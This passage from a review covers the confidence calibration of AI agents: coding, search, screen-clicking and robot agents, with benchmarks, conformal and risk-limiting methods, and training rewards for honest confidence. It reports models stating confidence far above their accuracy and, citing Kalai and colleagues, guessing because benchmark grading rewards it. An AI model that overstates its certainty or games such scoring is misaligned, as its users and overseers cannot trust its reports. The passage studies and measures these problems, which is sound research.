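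Barkan and colleagues also tested forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks that need only one attempt. Every model was overconfident here too, though most could rank the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at forecasting. The Claude family was an exception, since its stronger models were less overconfident and appeared to have higher AUROC, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models. The researchers turned off reasoning for these tasks because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its reasoning before giving its forecast.

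### Learning from failure

In a further experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model gave a forecast, chose whether to accept, and saw the result of every contract it accepted. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

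Every model still forecast more than 50% success after eight contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those offered, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not.

This is possible because a model that accepts every task doesn't use its ability to rank them. Suppose it starts declining the tasks it considers least promising, and accepts 70% of those it can solve and 30% of those it can't. It then earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per task offered, even though it is no better than before at distinguishing the tasks it can solve from those it can't.

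Two features of the set-up probably made learning easier than it would be in practice. For most of the models, the researchers used only tasks that all models had solved or all had failed, which should be easier to tell apart than borderline ones. The instructions also told the model that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. Some models still barely adjusted, which suggests that agents can't be relied on to correct themselves from experience.

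### Web search and code interpreters

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study of whether tools make agents more or less sure of wrong answers. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The tool was web search for factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and a code interpreter for mathematics (two years of the AIME competition and MATH-500). The table gives mean confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong, with each version's overall accuracy in brackets.

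| Benchmark | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (16%) | 0.901 (34%) | 0.948 (43%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (19%) | 0.911 (22%) | 0.967 (27%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12%) | 0.915 (4%) | 0.868 (18%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (16%) | 0.904 (6%) | 0.879 (20%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63%) | 0.913 (49%) | 0.890 (77%) |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. The paper reports that the differences between no tool and a trained tool are statistically significant.

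Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between coding and search agents to the feedback their tools give. A code interpreter returns an error when a program fails, so the agent learns that something is wrong. A search engine returns pages whether or not they answer the question, and the agent may become more confident just because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot study didn't test it. Researchers could test it directly by hiding the error messages or varying the quality of the search results and measuring whether confidence changes.

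The subject may matter as well as the tool, because the two tools were tested on different kinds of question. Confidence in mathematics began at 0.97 and could hardly have risen. The trained agents had also been through different training programmes, so the prompted versions are a fairer comparison. The changes in those versions are smaller, with rises of 2 and 5 points for search and falls of 5 to 6 points for code. Prompting the model to use code cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12% to 4%, so it was evidently struggling with the tool. A stronger model would see fewer error messages and might lose less confidence.

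The metric also excludes right answers, which search made nearly three times as common on Natural Questions. If the model without tools was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72, while the trained search agent had an ECE of 0.53. Search therefore probably improved overall calibration on that benchmark, even though it made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 0.67 without search and 0.70 with it, so calibration changed little. A code interpreter doesn't ensure good calibration either, since the trained code agent still had an ECE of about 0.69 on both AIME sets.

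The paper also proposes a training reward to improve calibration, tested on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pilot study used only the 3-billion-parameter model, but browsing benchmarks provide some evidence about larger models.

### Calibration on browsing benchmarks

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find on the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses 830 of them and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that every agent searches the same material. Each agent ran once with a basic keyword search and once with a much better search based on text embeddings. Calibration error is in percentage points, calculated the same way as for Humanity's Last Exam.

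| Agent | Accuracy, basic search | Error, basic search | Accuracy, better search | Error, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 14 | 70% | 9 |
| o3 | 49% | 13 | 63% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 29% | 46 | 43% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 30 | 37% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 22 | 36% | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 69 | 35% | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 52 | 29% | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 57 | 10% | 60 |

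With the better search, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but their calibration errors were 13, 25 and 55 points, respectively. Agents that search the web are therefore not always badly calibrated, and their accuracy is a poor indicator of their calibration.

Comparing the two search tools also gives a rough check on whether poor evidence inflates confidence. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 22 points lower with the basic search, but its calibration error was only 5 points higher. If the error is mostly overconfidence, its average confidence must have been around 17 points lower too. The same reasoning gives a drop of about 7 points for GPT-4.1. Both agents seem to have lowered their confidence when they found less, but not by enough.

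Chen and colleagues report that calibration error tends to fall when a model reasons for longer. This was true of gpt-oss-20B, whose error with the better search fell from 36 points at the lowest effort setting to 28 at the highest. But for gpt-oss-120B, the error stayed between 40 and 42 points while accuracy rose from 25% to 43%. If that model was overconfident, its confidence must have risen by about as much as its accuracy.

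Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, tested more than 20 systems on 289 questions written for the Chinese web. They conclude that adding search makes calibration worse, citing DeepSeek-R1, whose ECE rose from 59% without search to 65% with it. But its accuracy also fell, from 23% to 8%. If an overconfident model's confidence stayed the same, that drop would raise its ECE by about 16 points. DeepSeek-R1's ECE rose by only 6, so it was probably less confident with search.

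Doubao, ByteDance's search product, fits their conclusion better. Its deep-search mode was more accurate than its standard mode (26% against 19%), but its ECE was also higher (61% against 37%). Mean confidence was at most 56% in the standard mode, and probably near 87% in deep search if that mode was overconfident throughout. Longer searching seems to have raised Doubao's confidence much more than its accuracy. OpenAI's Deep Research, which also searches repeatedly, had both the highest accuracy (43%) and the lowest ECE (9%).

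Two details of the benchmark inflate some of these errors. The authors rewrote questions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek could both answer easily, so the final set contains more questions that those models get wrong. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam has a similar effect. The automated grader also recorded 100% confidence whenever a reply didn't state a confidence level.

### Overconfident but informative

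A search agent's confidence can be useful even when it is far too high. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer BrowseComp questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the models reported 90–94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. But almost no answers with confidence below 70% were right, and answers with confidence above 95% were right more than twice as often as answers overall. The researchers told the agents to assume every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find it, which may have raised their confidence.

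The scores also help to choose between attempts at the same question, which a good pooled AUROC doesn't guarantee. When gpt-oss-120B answered each question ten times, the most common answer was correct 47.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by its confidence raised this to 52.2%. The gain for DeepSeek-V3.1 was smaller, from 36.7% to 38.7%, and on the Chinese benchmark it was zero.

Ou and colleagues then let the agent stop once its confidence passed a threshold chosen on separate questions. With gpt-oss-120B, this matched the weighted vote, at 52.1%, using an average of 3.8 attempts instead of ten.

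Coding agents' forecasts on SWE-bench Pro were much less informative than search agents' forecasts, perhaps partly because patches are harder to check. A search agent can compare a candidate answer with each clue in the question, and it can see what a failed search didn't find. An agent reviewing a patch has to predict how the code will behave under tests it can't see, and Kaddour and colleagues didn't let their reviewing agents run anything. An agent that could write and run its own tests might forecast better, but tests that miss the fault could also make it overconfident.

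## How reliable is the confidence of agents that click on screens or move robots?

Computer-use agents click on a screen and robots move an arm, whereas coding and search agents act by writing text. Several confidence scores separate correct clicks from incorrect ones fairly well. There is less evidence that any score gives accurate probabilities, and nearly all of it comes from single clicks or simulated robots.

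### From a screenshot to a click

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "Save the file". Its VLM writes the position of the click as text, for example "502, 317", one digit at a time, and a program clicks there. Any point inside the target's box counts as correct, so a button 40 pixels wide has 40 correct horizontal coordinates. A model can assign a high probability to the button as a whole but spread it across those pixels, so the exact numbers it writes have a low probability. In the same way, each wording of an answer has a low probability when the answer can be worded in many ways.

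Wrong clicks differ in how much harm they do. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent may recover from a near miss, while a click on an unrelated control may trigger an unwanted action. For example, if the agent clicks on blank space beside "Save", nothing happens and it can try again, but clicking "Delete" may erase the file.

They measure how bad a miss is by its distance from the target's centre, divided by the square root of the target's area. This is only a rough guide to harm. If menu items are 100 pixels wide and 25 high, clicking the centre of "Delete" when the target is "Save", just above it, counts as a miss of 0.5. Clicking blank space 200 pixels from the target's centre counts as a miss of 4, though it would probably do less harm.

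Ranking misses by distance often requires a different confidence score from the one that best separates right clicks from wrong ones. On open models, the same method was best at both in only 2 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

### Which scores pick out wrong clicks?

In June 2026, Kumar and colleagues released ARGUS, a benchmark of methods for estimating confidence in single clicks. It tests 27 methods on four open models and eight methods on three closed models, all on the same four datasets. The open models include two general VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 72 billion parameters) and two models specialized in clicking (UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B). Accuracy ranged from 15% to 96%.

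The table groups the methods into seven families. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest AUROC of the family's best method across combinations of model and dataset.

| Family | What the score uses | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and probes | Hidden states | 0.76–0.89 | – |
| Hybrid | How many sampled clicks land near the main one, often combined with token probabilities | 0.70–0.87 | 0.51–0.80 |
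| Logit | Token probabilities | 0.66–0.87 | – |
| Attention | Token probabilities, weighted by the model's attention | 0.69–0.85 | – |
| Sampling | Spread of repeated clicks | 0.51–0.82 | 0.51–0.78 |
| Perturbation | Change in the click when the instruction or image is altered slightly | 0.57–0.77 | 0.48–0.88 |
| Verbalized | Written confidence (and P(True) on open models) | 0.52–0.72 | 0.52–0.97 |

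Methods based on hidden states had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 open combinations. They had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to labelled clicks from the same model and dataset, while most other methods used no labels.

Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset, then correlated the rankings to see whether the methods that work best in one combination also work best in others. The mean correlation was 0.705 across all 120 pairs of open combinations, 0.79 when only the dataset changed, and 0.69 when only the model changed. Because the researchers refitted the probes each time, this suggests that a newly fitted probe will probably work well again, but it doesn't show that an existing probe will work on new data without refitting.

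Method rankings from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model barely carried over to the closed models. The mean correlation between rankings of the eight methods was 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37). Open models still had a mean correlation of 0.62 on the same eight, so the small number of methods doesn't explain the drop. The 0.08 average combines strong positive and negative correlations. Two of the four for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were above 0.8, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had one below −0.7. Rankings also differed among the closed-model combinations, with a mean correlation of 0.13, so a builder has to test the methods on the model they plan to use.

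On closed models, the best method in six of the 12 combinations was the share of sampled clicks near the main click, and in the other six it was written confidence. Gemini's written confidence reached an AUROC of 0.97 on ScreenSpot-V2, an easy dataset of everyday apps and websites. Its scores clustered near 100%, where 95% of clicks were right, and at 0%, where 2% were.

That result may not hold in normal use. Gemini got only 45% of these clicks right, while the open models got at least 88% right. The benchmark allowed one attempt and no tools, which may have caused many of Gemini's mistakes, and mistakes of that kind could be unusually easy for the model to detect.

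### How large a region must contain the target?

An agent can express its confidence as a region that should contain the target, rather than as a probability. Conformal prediction sets the region's size from past errors, and its guarantee about how often the region contains the target doesn't depend on how the model works.

Suppose a builder has nine past clicks with known targets. Their distances from the target's centre, in pixels, were 4, 6, 9, 11, 15, 22, 40, 130 and 610. The builder wants a disk around the next click that contains the target's centre with a probability of at least 80%. If the tenth click comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are put in order. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine, so the radius is 130 pixels. For 90%, it would be 610. With *n*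 past errors and an allowed failure rate of α, the radius is the *k*-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The guarantee applies on average, so a radius with 90% coverage overall may contain 99% of targets in a web browser and 60% in a drawing program. It covers whether the target's centre is in the disk, which is different from whether the click is right. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, and the coverage a builder gets depends on the particular set used. With 60 past clicks, a builder aiming for 90% will typically end up about 4 points above or below it.

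Kumar and colleagues found that the disks had to be large. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software such as Photoshop, the open models needed a radius of between 833 and 1,547 pixels for 90% coverage. An adaptive version divides each past error by the model's uncertainty score, takes the same kind of cut-off, and multiplies it by the score for the new click, so more uncertain clicks get larger disks. This cut the average radius by 20–35% in the paper's examples, though the figure in its abstract is 40–60%. For POINTS-GUI-G on OSWorld-G, a set of desktop tasks, the radius fell from 743 to 481 pixels. That disk is still 962 pixels across, about half the width of a standard 1,920-pixel screen, and would usually contain many controls.

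The guarantee fails when new clicks come from a different population. On ScreenSpot-V2, which covers everyday apps, a radius of 132 to 269 pixels was enough for 90% coverage. If a builder calibrated on those apps and then used the agent on professional software, coverage would fall below 90%, and the method doesn't limit how far.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro with disks meant to cover 95%, 90% and 80% of targets, but the disks covered slightly fewer, at 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. They suspect that the calibration clicks differed from the test clicks. But they split the same set of clicks in 50 different ways, which should make the two groups similar on average. A simpler explanation is that their formula uses *n*, the number of calibration clicks, where the standard one uses *n* + 1. With 60 calibration clicks, that alone would lower coverage to about 93%, 89% and 79%.

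### Limiting the share of wrong clicks

An agent has to either click or hold back, and a large disk doesn't determine which it should do. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) instead sets an uncertainty threshold that limits the share of executed clicks that are wrong.

SafeGround asks the model for the same click ten times, with some randomness, and groups the results into regions of the screen. Uncertainty is high if the top two regions get a similar number of clicks or if the clicks are spread over many regions. The method doesn't need access to token probabilities or hidden states.

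SafeGround then tries different thresholds on clicks with known targets. Suppose the builder will accept at most 30% wrong clicks, and one threshold lets through 100 calibration clicks, 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 20%, but the true rate could be higher, so SafeGround calculates the highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence (the Clopper–Pearson bound). This bound is about 28%, which is below the 30% limit, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold lets through 200 clicks, 52 of them wrong. Its observed error rate is only 26%, but its bound is about 32%, so it fails. SafeGround keeps the loosest threshold that passes.

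This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the share of wrong clicks among those executed stays within the limit, as long as new clicks resemble the calibration clicks. The 95% may be slightly optimistic, because the bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds gives more chances for one to pass by luck. The limit also counts all wrong clicks equally, whether they land on blank space or on "Delete".

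Wang and colleagues tested six open models on ScreenSpot-Pro. When a click was too uncertain, the system passed it to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini was right 53.3% of the time when it handled every click itself.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with deferral, 34% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.75 | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 0.82 | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 0.78 | 45.7% | 55.2% |
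| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.80 | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.81 | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 0.63 | 46.9% | Not attainable |

With Holo1.5-7B, the combined system was more accurate than either model alone, because the small model was right more often on the clicks it kept than Gemini was on average. Most of the other combinations were only slightly better than Gemini alone, but they called Gemini less often.

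The strictest error limit in the table of results allows 34% of clicks to be wrong, and the lowest limit GTA1-7B could meet was 46%. Below some level, no threshold can meet the limit, because some wrong clicks look as certain as the right ones. SafeGround usefully reveals this before deployment, but an agent that could get a third of its clicks wrong is too unreliable to approve payments. The limit also doesn't apply to the clicks that Gemini makes, and the best combined system still got 41% of all clicks wrong.

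### Weighting digits by their place value

Sampling ten clicks takes about ten times as much computation as making one. In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, proposed a cheaper score that uses the probabilities the model computes while writing a single click. If the model hesitates between 502 and 508, both points probably lie on the same button. If it hesitates between 502 and 602, they probably don't. The score therefore takes the entropy of each digit, *H*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many digits, and weights it by place value:

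$$U = \frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}} + 10\,H_{\text{tens}} + H_{\text{units}}}{111}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 in the hundreds digit and 2.29 in the units digit, while an incorrect click had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average over the digits gave the correct click a higher uncertainty score than the incorrect one, 1.41 compared with 0.92. With weighting, the correct click scored 0.35 and the incorrect one 1.90, so the incorrect click was rated more uncertain, as it should be.

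On ScreenSpot-Pro, the weighted score had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90 for three open agents, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 for SafeGround's combined score. Most of the advantage came from using only the coordinate digits. Weighting them added 0.02 on average for these agents, though it added 0.07 across eight agents on ScreenSpot-V2. The method has a weakness at round numbers, because when a model's probability is split between 499 and 501, the hundreds digit is uncertain even though the two points are only 2 pixels apart.

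The score ranks clicks but isn't a probability. Li and colleagues also show why the usual average of token probabilities is a poor substitute. For the agent MAI-UI-8B, that average was 95% on ScreenSpot-V2, where 94.5% of clicks were right, and 94% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where only 49% were. The agent was therefore overconfident by 45 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, even though it seemed well calibrated on ScreenSpot-V2.

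### Reading a robot's chance of success from its movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and produces commands for a robot's motors. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that write each movement as tokens. OpenVLA, for example, writes seven tokens per movement, covering such things as the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper. The confidence score is the average probability of the *D* chosen tokens:

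$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k\, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of token *k* for dimension *d* of the movement at step *t*. The score measures the model's confidence in its next movement, and the researchers test whether it also works as the probability that the whole task will succeed. Because the score is an average, it can stay high even when one token has a low probability. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper token has 0.40, the score is still 0.87.

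They ran four VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, with 500 runs per model on each set of tasks. For OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply between the start and about the middle of a run, then levelled off or got worse. The confidence score also separated successful runs from failed ones best around the middle. Near the end, a robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still have high confidence in its next movement, even though its chance of completing the task is close to zero.

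A live robot can't use this pattern directly, because nobody knows where the middle of a run is until the run ends. The comparison may also make mid-run confidence look more reliable than it is. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, their midpoint comes later, when the fault may already be visible.

Zollo and Zemel tested prompt ensembles. They had a language model rephrase each instruction 20 times, for example "grasp the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and averaged the confidence over the versions. The robot still acted on the original wording. Expected calibration error fell in five of six settings, by up to about 40% of its original value for OpenVLA.

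**Per-dimension Platt scaling** fits a separate S-shaped correction to the confidence for each dimension of movement before averaging. The researchers used it because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. In every setting, it gave a lower ECE than a single correction of the overall score, by almost 20% in some. It needs labelled runs from the same tasks, and each calibration set here had 100.

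### When a robot has no action tokens

Many newer VLAs produce smooth, continuous movements instead of tokens, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead bases confidence on how familiar the robot's situation is.

One method trains a small network to predict random labels from the hidden states of a vision-language-action model (VLA) during successful demonstrations. Each step of each demonstration gets its own random string of +1s and −1s. The labels contain no information, so for a situation that occurs *n* times, the best prediction is the average of its *n* random strings. The expected square of this average is 1/*n* per label, which is 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times. Large outputs therefore indicate unfamiliar situations. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before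 the robot grasps an object but not afterwards. Platt scaling on runs with known outcomes then turns the result into a probability.

The table shows results in LIBERO for π0.5, a VLA without action tokens that succeeded in about 91% of runs.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same success rate for every run | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
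| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

The constant forecast had the lowest ECE but couldn't identify any failing runs. Huang and colleagues think something similar happened to the prompt ensemble when they tested it on a version of OpenVLA, because its scores clustered near the average success rate. The 40% fall in ECE from rephrasing is therefore weak evidence that rephrasing helps to spot failures.

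VLAConf's AUROC needs a further check, because the step number may reveal which runs fail, as it did in ALFWorld. Removing the step number worsened the Brier score from 0.067 to 0.088, close to the constant forecast's score. This could be because familiarity depends on the stage of the task, or because the network learned to recognize long runs. The comparison doesn't include a forecast from the step number alone, which would help to separate the two explanations.

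The researchers also used the scores to decide when an expert controller should briefly take over. In 300 simulated runs, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7% when the expert helped in 10% of runs chosen by score, and to 89.7% when it helped in 9% chosen at random. But the researchers chose runs by score only after ranking complete recordings, which a live system couldn't do. Success was only 92.0% when the expert helped in 30% of runs, so the gains at individual settings are uncertain.

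### What single clicks and simulations say about whole tasks

The click benchmarks specify what to click. In a real task, the agent has to decide that itself, so it can click exactly where it aimed and still take the wrong step. Its confidence in the location doesn't measure how likely that mistake is.

A guarantee for single clicks also weakens over a sequence, because errors accumulate. The agent may recover from most of its misses, but one click on "Delete" may be enough to do harm. Each click also determines the next screen, so after a mistake the agent may face screens unlike any in the calibration set. Both conformal disks and SafeGround's limit assume that this doesn't happen.

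The robot studies score whole tasks, but mostly short ones in one simulator, with models already tuned to those tasks. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge that simulation leaves out sensor noise, delays and hardware faults, and that repeating their study on physical robots would take thousands of runs.

Huang and colleagues report 151 runs on a real robot arm. The Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's actual success rate would have done slightly better, with scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Nobody knows those rates in advance, but the comparison gives little support to the paper's claim that its confidence score remains informative on physical robots. With only about 50 runs per task, even a perfectly calibrated confidence score could produce the reported ECEs of 0.05 to 0.16 by chance.

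## Why are models overconfident, and what reduces it?

Most training and testing measures whether an answer is right and ignores the model's confidence, which probably explains why so much overconfidence persists. Correcting the confidence scores after training removes most of the average calibration error and takes almost no computation. It can't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which requires new information or further training.

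### Causes

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because training and tests reward guessing. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, answering earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. Developers who train or select models on these scores will tend to get models that guess when unsure.

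This argument explains guessing better than it explains high confidence. A guess earns 0.3 points on average whether the model writes "30%" or "100%" beside it, so the grading neither raises the stated confidence nor corrects it. The results for tool-using agents in *The Confidence Dichotomy* are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, raised the search agent's confidence in its wrong answers but lowered the code agent's. The search agent's reward depended only on the answer and the format of the reply.

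There is also some evidence that overconfidence arises after pretraining. A base model learns to predict text by minimizing log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that agreement among a model's sampled answers was reliably calibrated only for base models. Later training therefore seems to cause some of the miscalibration, though the comparison doesn't show which part of that training is responsible.

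Another cause of overconfidence is labelling an answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that average P(True) rose by 0.16 when they relabelled identical answers this way. Accuracy was the same under both labels, so at least one of the two averages must have differed from it by at least 0.08. Changing the prompt to present the answer as a user's suggestion might therefore remove some overconfidence, although the study covered only text models.

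Models also misread images. Xiao and colleagues trained a VLM to give better confidence scores, then reviewed 1,000 responses by hand. Among wrong answers that still had a confidence above 40%, the most common fault was a visual detail the model invented or misperceived. Flawed reasoning and reliance on familiar patterns accounted for the rest.

### Correcting the scores after training

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores without changing the model. A developer uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a mapping from raw to corrected confidence, then applies it to new answers.

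Suppose a VLM writes "95%" on 100 marked answers, "80%" on another 100 and "60%" on a third 100, and its accuracy in these groups is 60%, 45% and 25%. Every score is 35 points too high. Three common mappings would correct them as follows, with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>):

- **Temperature scaling** gives σ(ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))/*T*). The best *T* here is about 22.
- **Platt scaling** fits a slope and an intercept, giving σ(*ac* + *d*). The best fit here is σ(4.3*c* − 3.665).
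- **Isotonic regression** fits the best mapping that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve.

| Raw confidence | Share right | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 45% | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| 60% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Temperature scaling does badly here, as with the agents on HLE, because it can't move a confidence score across 50%. Isotonic regression fits these 300 answers perfectly but may not fit the next 300 as well, since each share of correct answers has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. If the answers at 95% confidence had been right only 40% of the time, less often than those at 80%, isotonic regression would have merged the two groups and given both 42.5%.

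Byun and colleagues always fitted such mappings on different answers from those used for scoring. Platt scaling cut the average ECE of written percentages from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended medical questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed ones. Isotonic regression did slightly better, at 0.035 and 0.029. ACE fell less, to about 0.10 in each case.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Platt scaling did not change AUROC for any model, because a mapping that always increases keeps every pair of scores in the same order and creates no new ties. In the example with 300 answers, AUROC is 0.66 before and after Platt scaling. A wrong answer that started at 95% still ranks above a right one that started at 80%, even though both scores are lower after scaling. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because merging groups turns some ordered pairs into ties.

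To change the order, the mapping needs something besides the confidence score. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score *h*, which is higher when an answer seems less grounded in the image:

$$s = \sigma(ac + bh + d)$$

The hallucination score comes from an existing method, VASE, which samples ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, contrasts the two sets, and measures how widely the meanings spread. Suppose the fitted formula is σ(4*c* − *h* − 2), where *c* is the confidence and *h* is the hallucination score. A right answer with a confidence of 0.80 and a hallucination score of 0.2 gets 0.73, so it now ranks above a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 1.8, which gets 0.50.

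Across all eight models, this raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. Calibration stayed about as good as with ordinary Platt scaling. The table shows AUROC on open-ended questions for three models. The last column shows semantic entropy, which also uses repeated answers but no altered image, written percentage or marked examples.

| Model | Written percentage | With hallucination score | Semantic entropy alone |
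|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 | 0.771 | 0.666 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.614 | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.723 |

For two of the three models, semantic entropy alone did slightly better than the combined score, so much of their gain may come from sampling repeatedly rather than from checking the picture. The combination clearly helped the third model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

On closed questions, the hallucination score helped inconsistently and sometimes lowered AUROC. Adding the margin between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" worked better, raising AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

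Byun and colleagues report that 10 to 25 marked answers give most of the benefit, and that results level off at 100 to 200. Using 100 to 200 is safer because, with only 25 answers, the standard error of overall accuracy is about 10 points when half are right, so the corrected scores could easily be too high or too low by that much.

### Paying for honest confidence

Training can also target the confidence number directly. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind for text models in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* for the stated confidence, the reward is

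$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

$$q - (c-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (c-q)^2.$$

The best report is *c* = *q*, which earns *q*². That amount grows with *q*, so the reward favours both honest confidence and better answers.

Xuan and colleagues object that a right answer at 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer at 0%. This could matter on hard questions. If the model has a 5% chance of success and reports 5% confidence, it earns 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.05 under a reward for accuracy alone. The reward therefore gives very little incentive to improve on questions that the model almost always fails. Multiplying the squared penalty by a weight λ of 1/3 raises the average to 0.034 and still makes *c* = *q* the best report.

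They also propose a margin-separated reward, which gives right and wrong answers different weights:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-c)^2\right) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2 c^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Every right answer now earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. But the reward isn't proper for every choice of weights. The slope of the expected reward with respect to *c* is

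$$2\beta_1 q(1-c) - 2\beta_2(1-q)c,$$

and setting it to zero gives the best report:

$$c^* = \frac{\beta_1 q}{\beta_1 q + \beta_2(1-q)}$$

This equals *q* for every *q* only if β<sub>1</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by reporting 75% if β<sub>1</sub> is twice β<sub>2</sub>, and 43% if β<sub>2</sub> is twice β<sub>1</sub>. The weights multiply the odds by a constant, so recalibration could undo the distortion, but the reward would no longer train the model to report its actual chance of being right.

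With equal weights β, the formula simplifies to

$$R = (1+\beta)\,y - \beta(c-y)^2.$$

That is the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. With β = 1/2, for example, it is 1.5 times the Brier reward with λ = 1/3. The training method compares several attempts at each question and standardizes their rewards, so the factor of 1.5 makes almost no difference, except to the relative size of the penalty for badly formatted replies. The margin-separated reward is either improper or nearly the same as the weighted Brier reward.

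Xuan and colleagues report that their training cut the ECE of search agents by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms. The gain in AUROC is more interesting, because rescaling couldn't have produced it. The comparison with temperature scaling is weak because they set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it, which only lowers a confidence of 95% to 88%. That correction was far too small, since the trained search agent in their pilot study got only 43% of Natural Questions right.

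### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A VLM can misread a diagram and then reason perfectly, or read it correctly and make an algebra mistake. In VL-Calibration, Xiao and colleagues train the model to describe the image, reason about it, and rate each part from 0 to 10. With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}}+c_{\text{reas}}}$$

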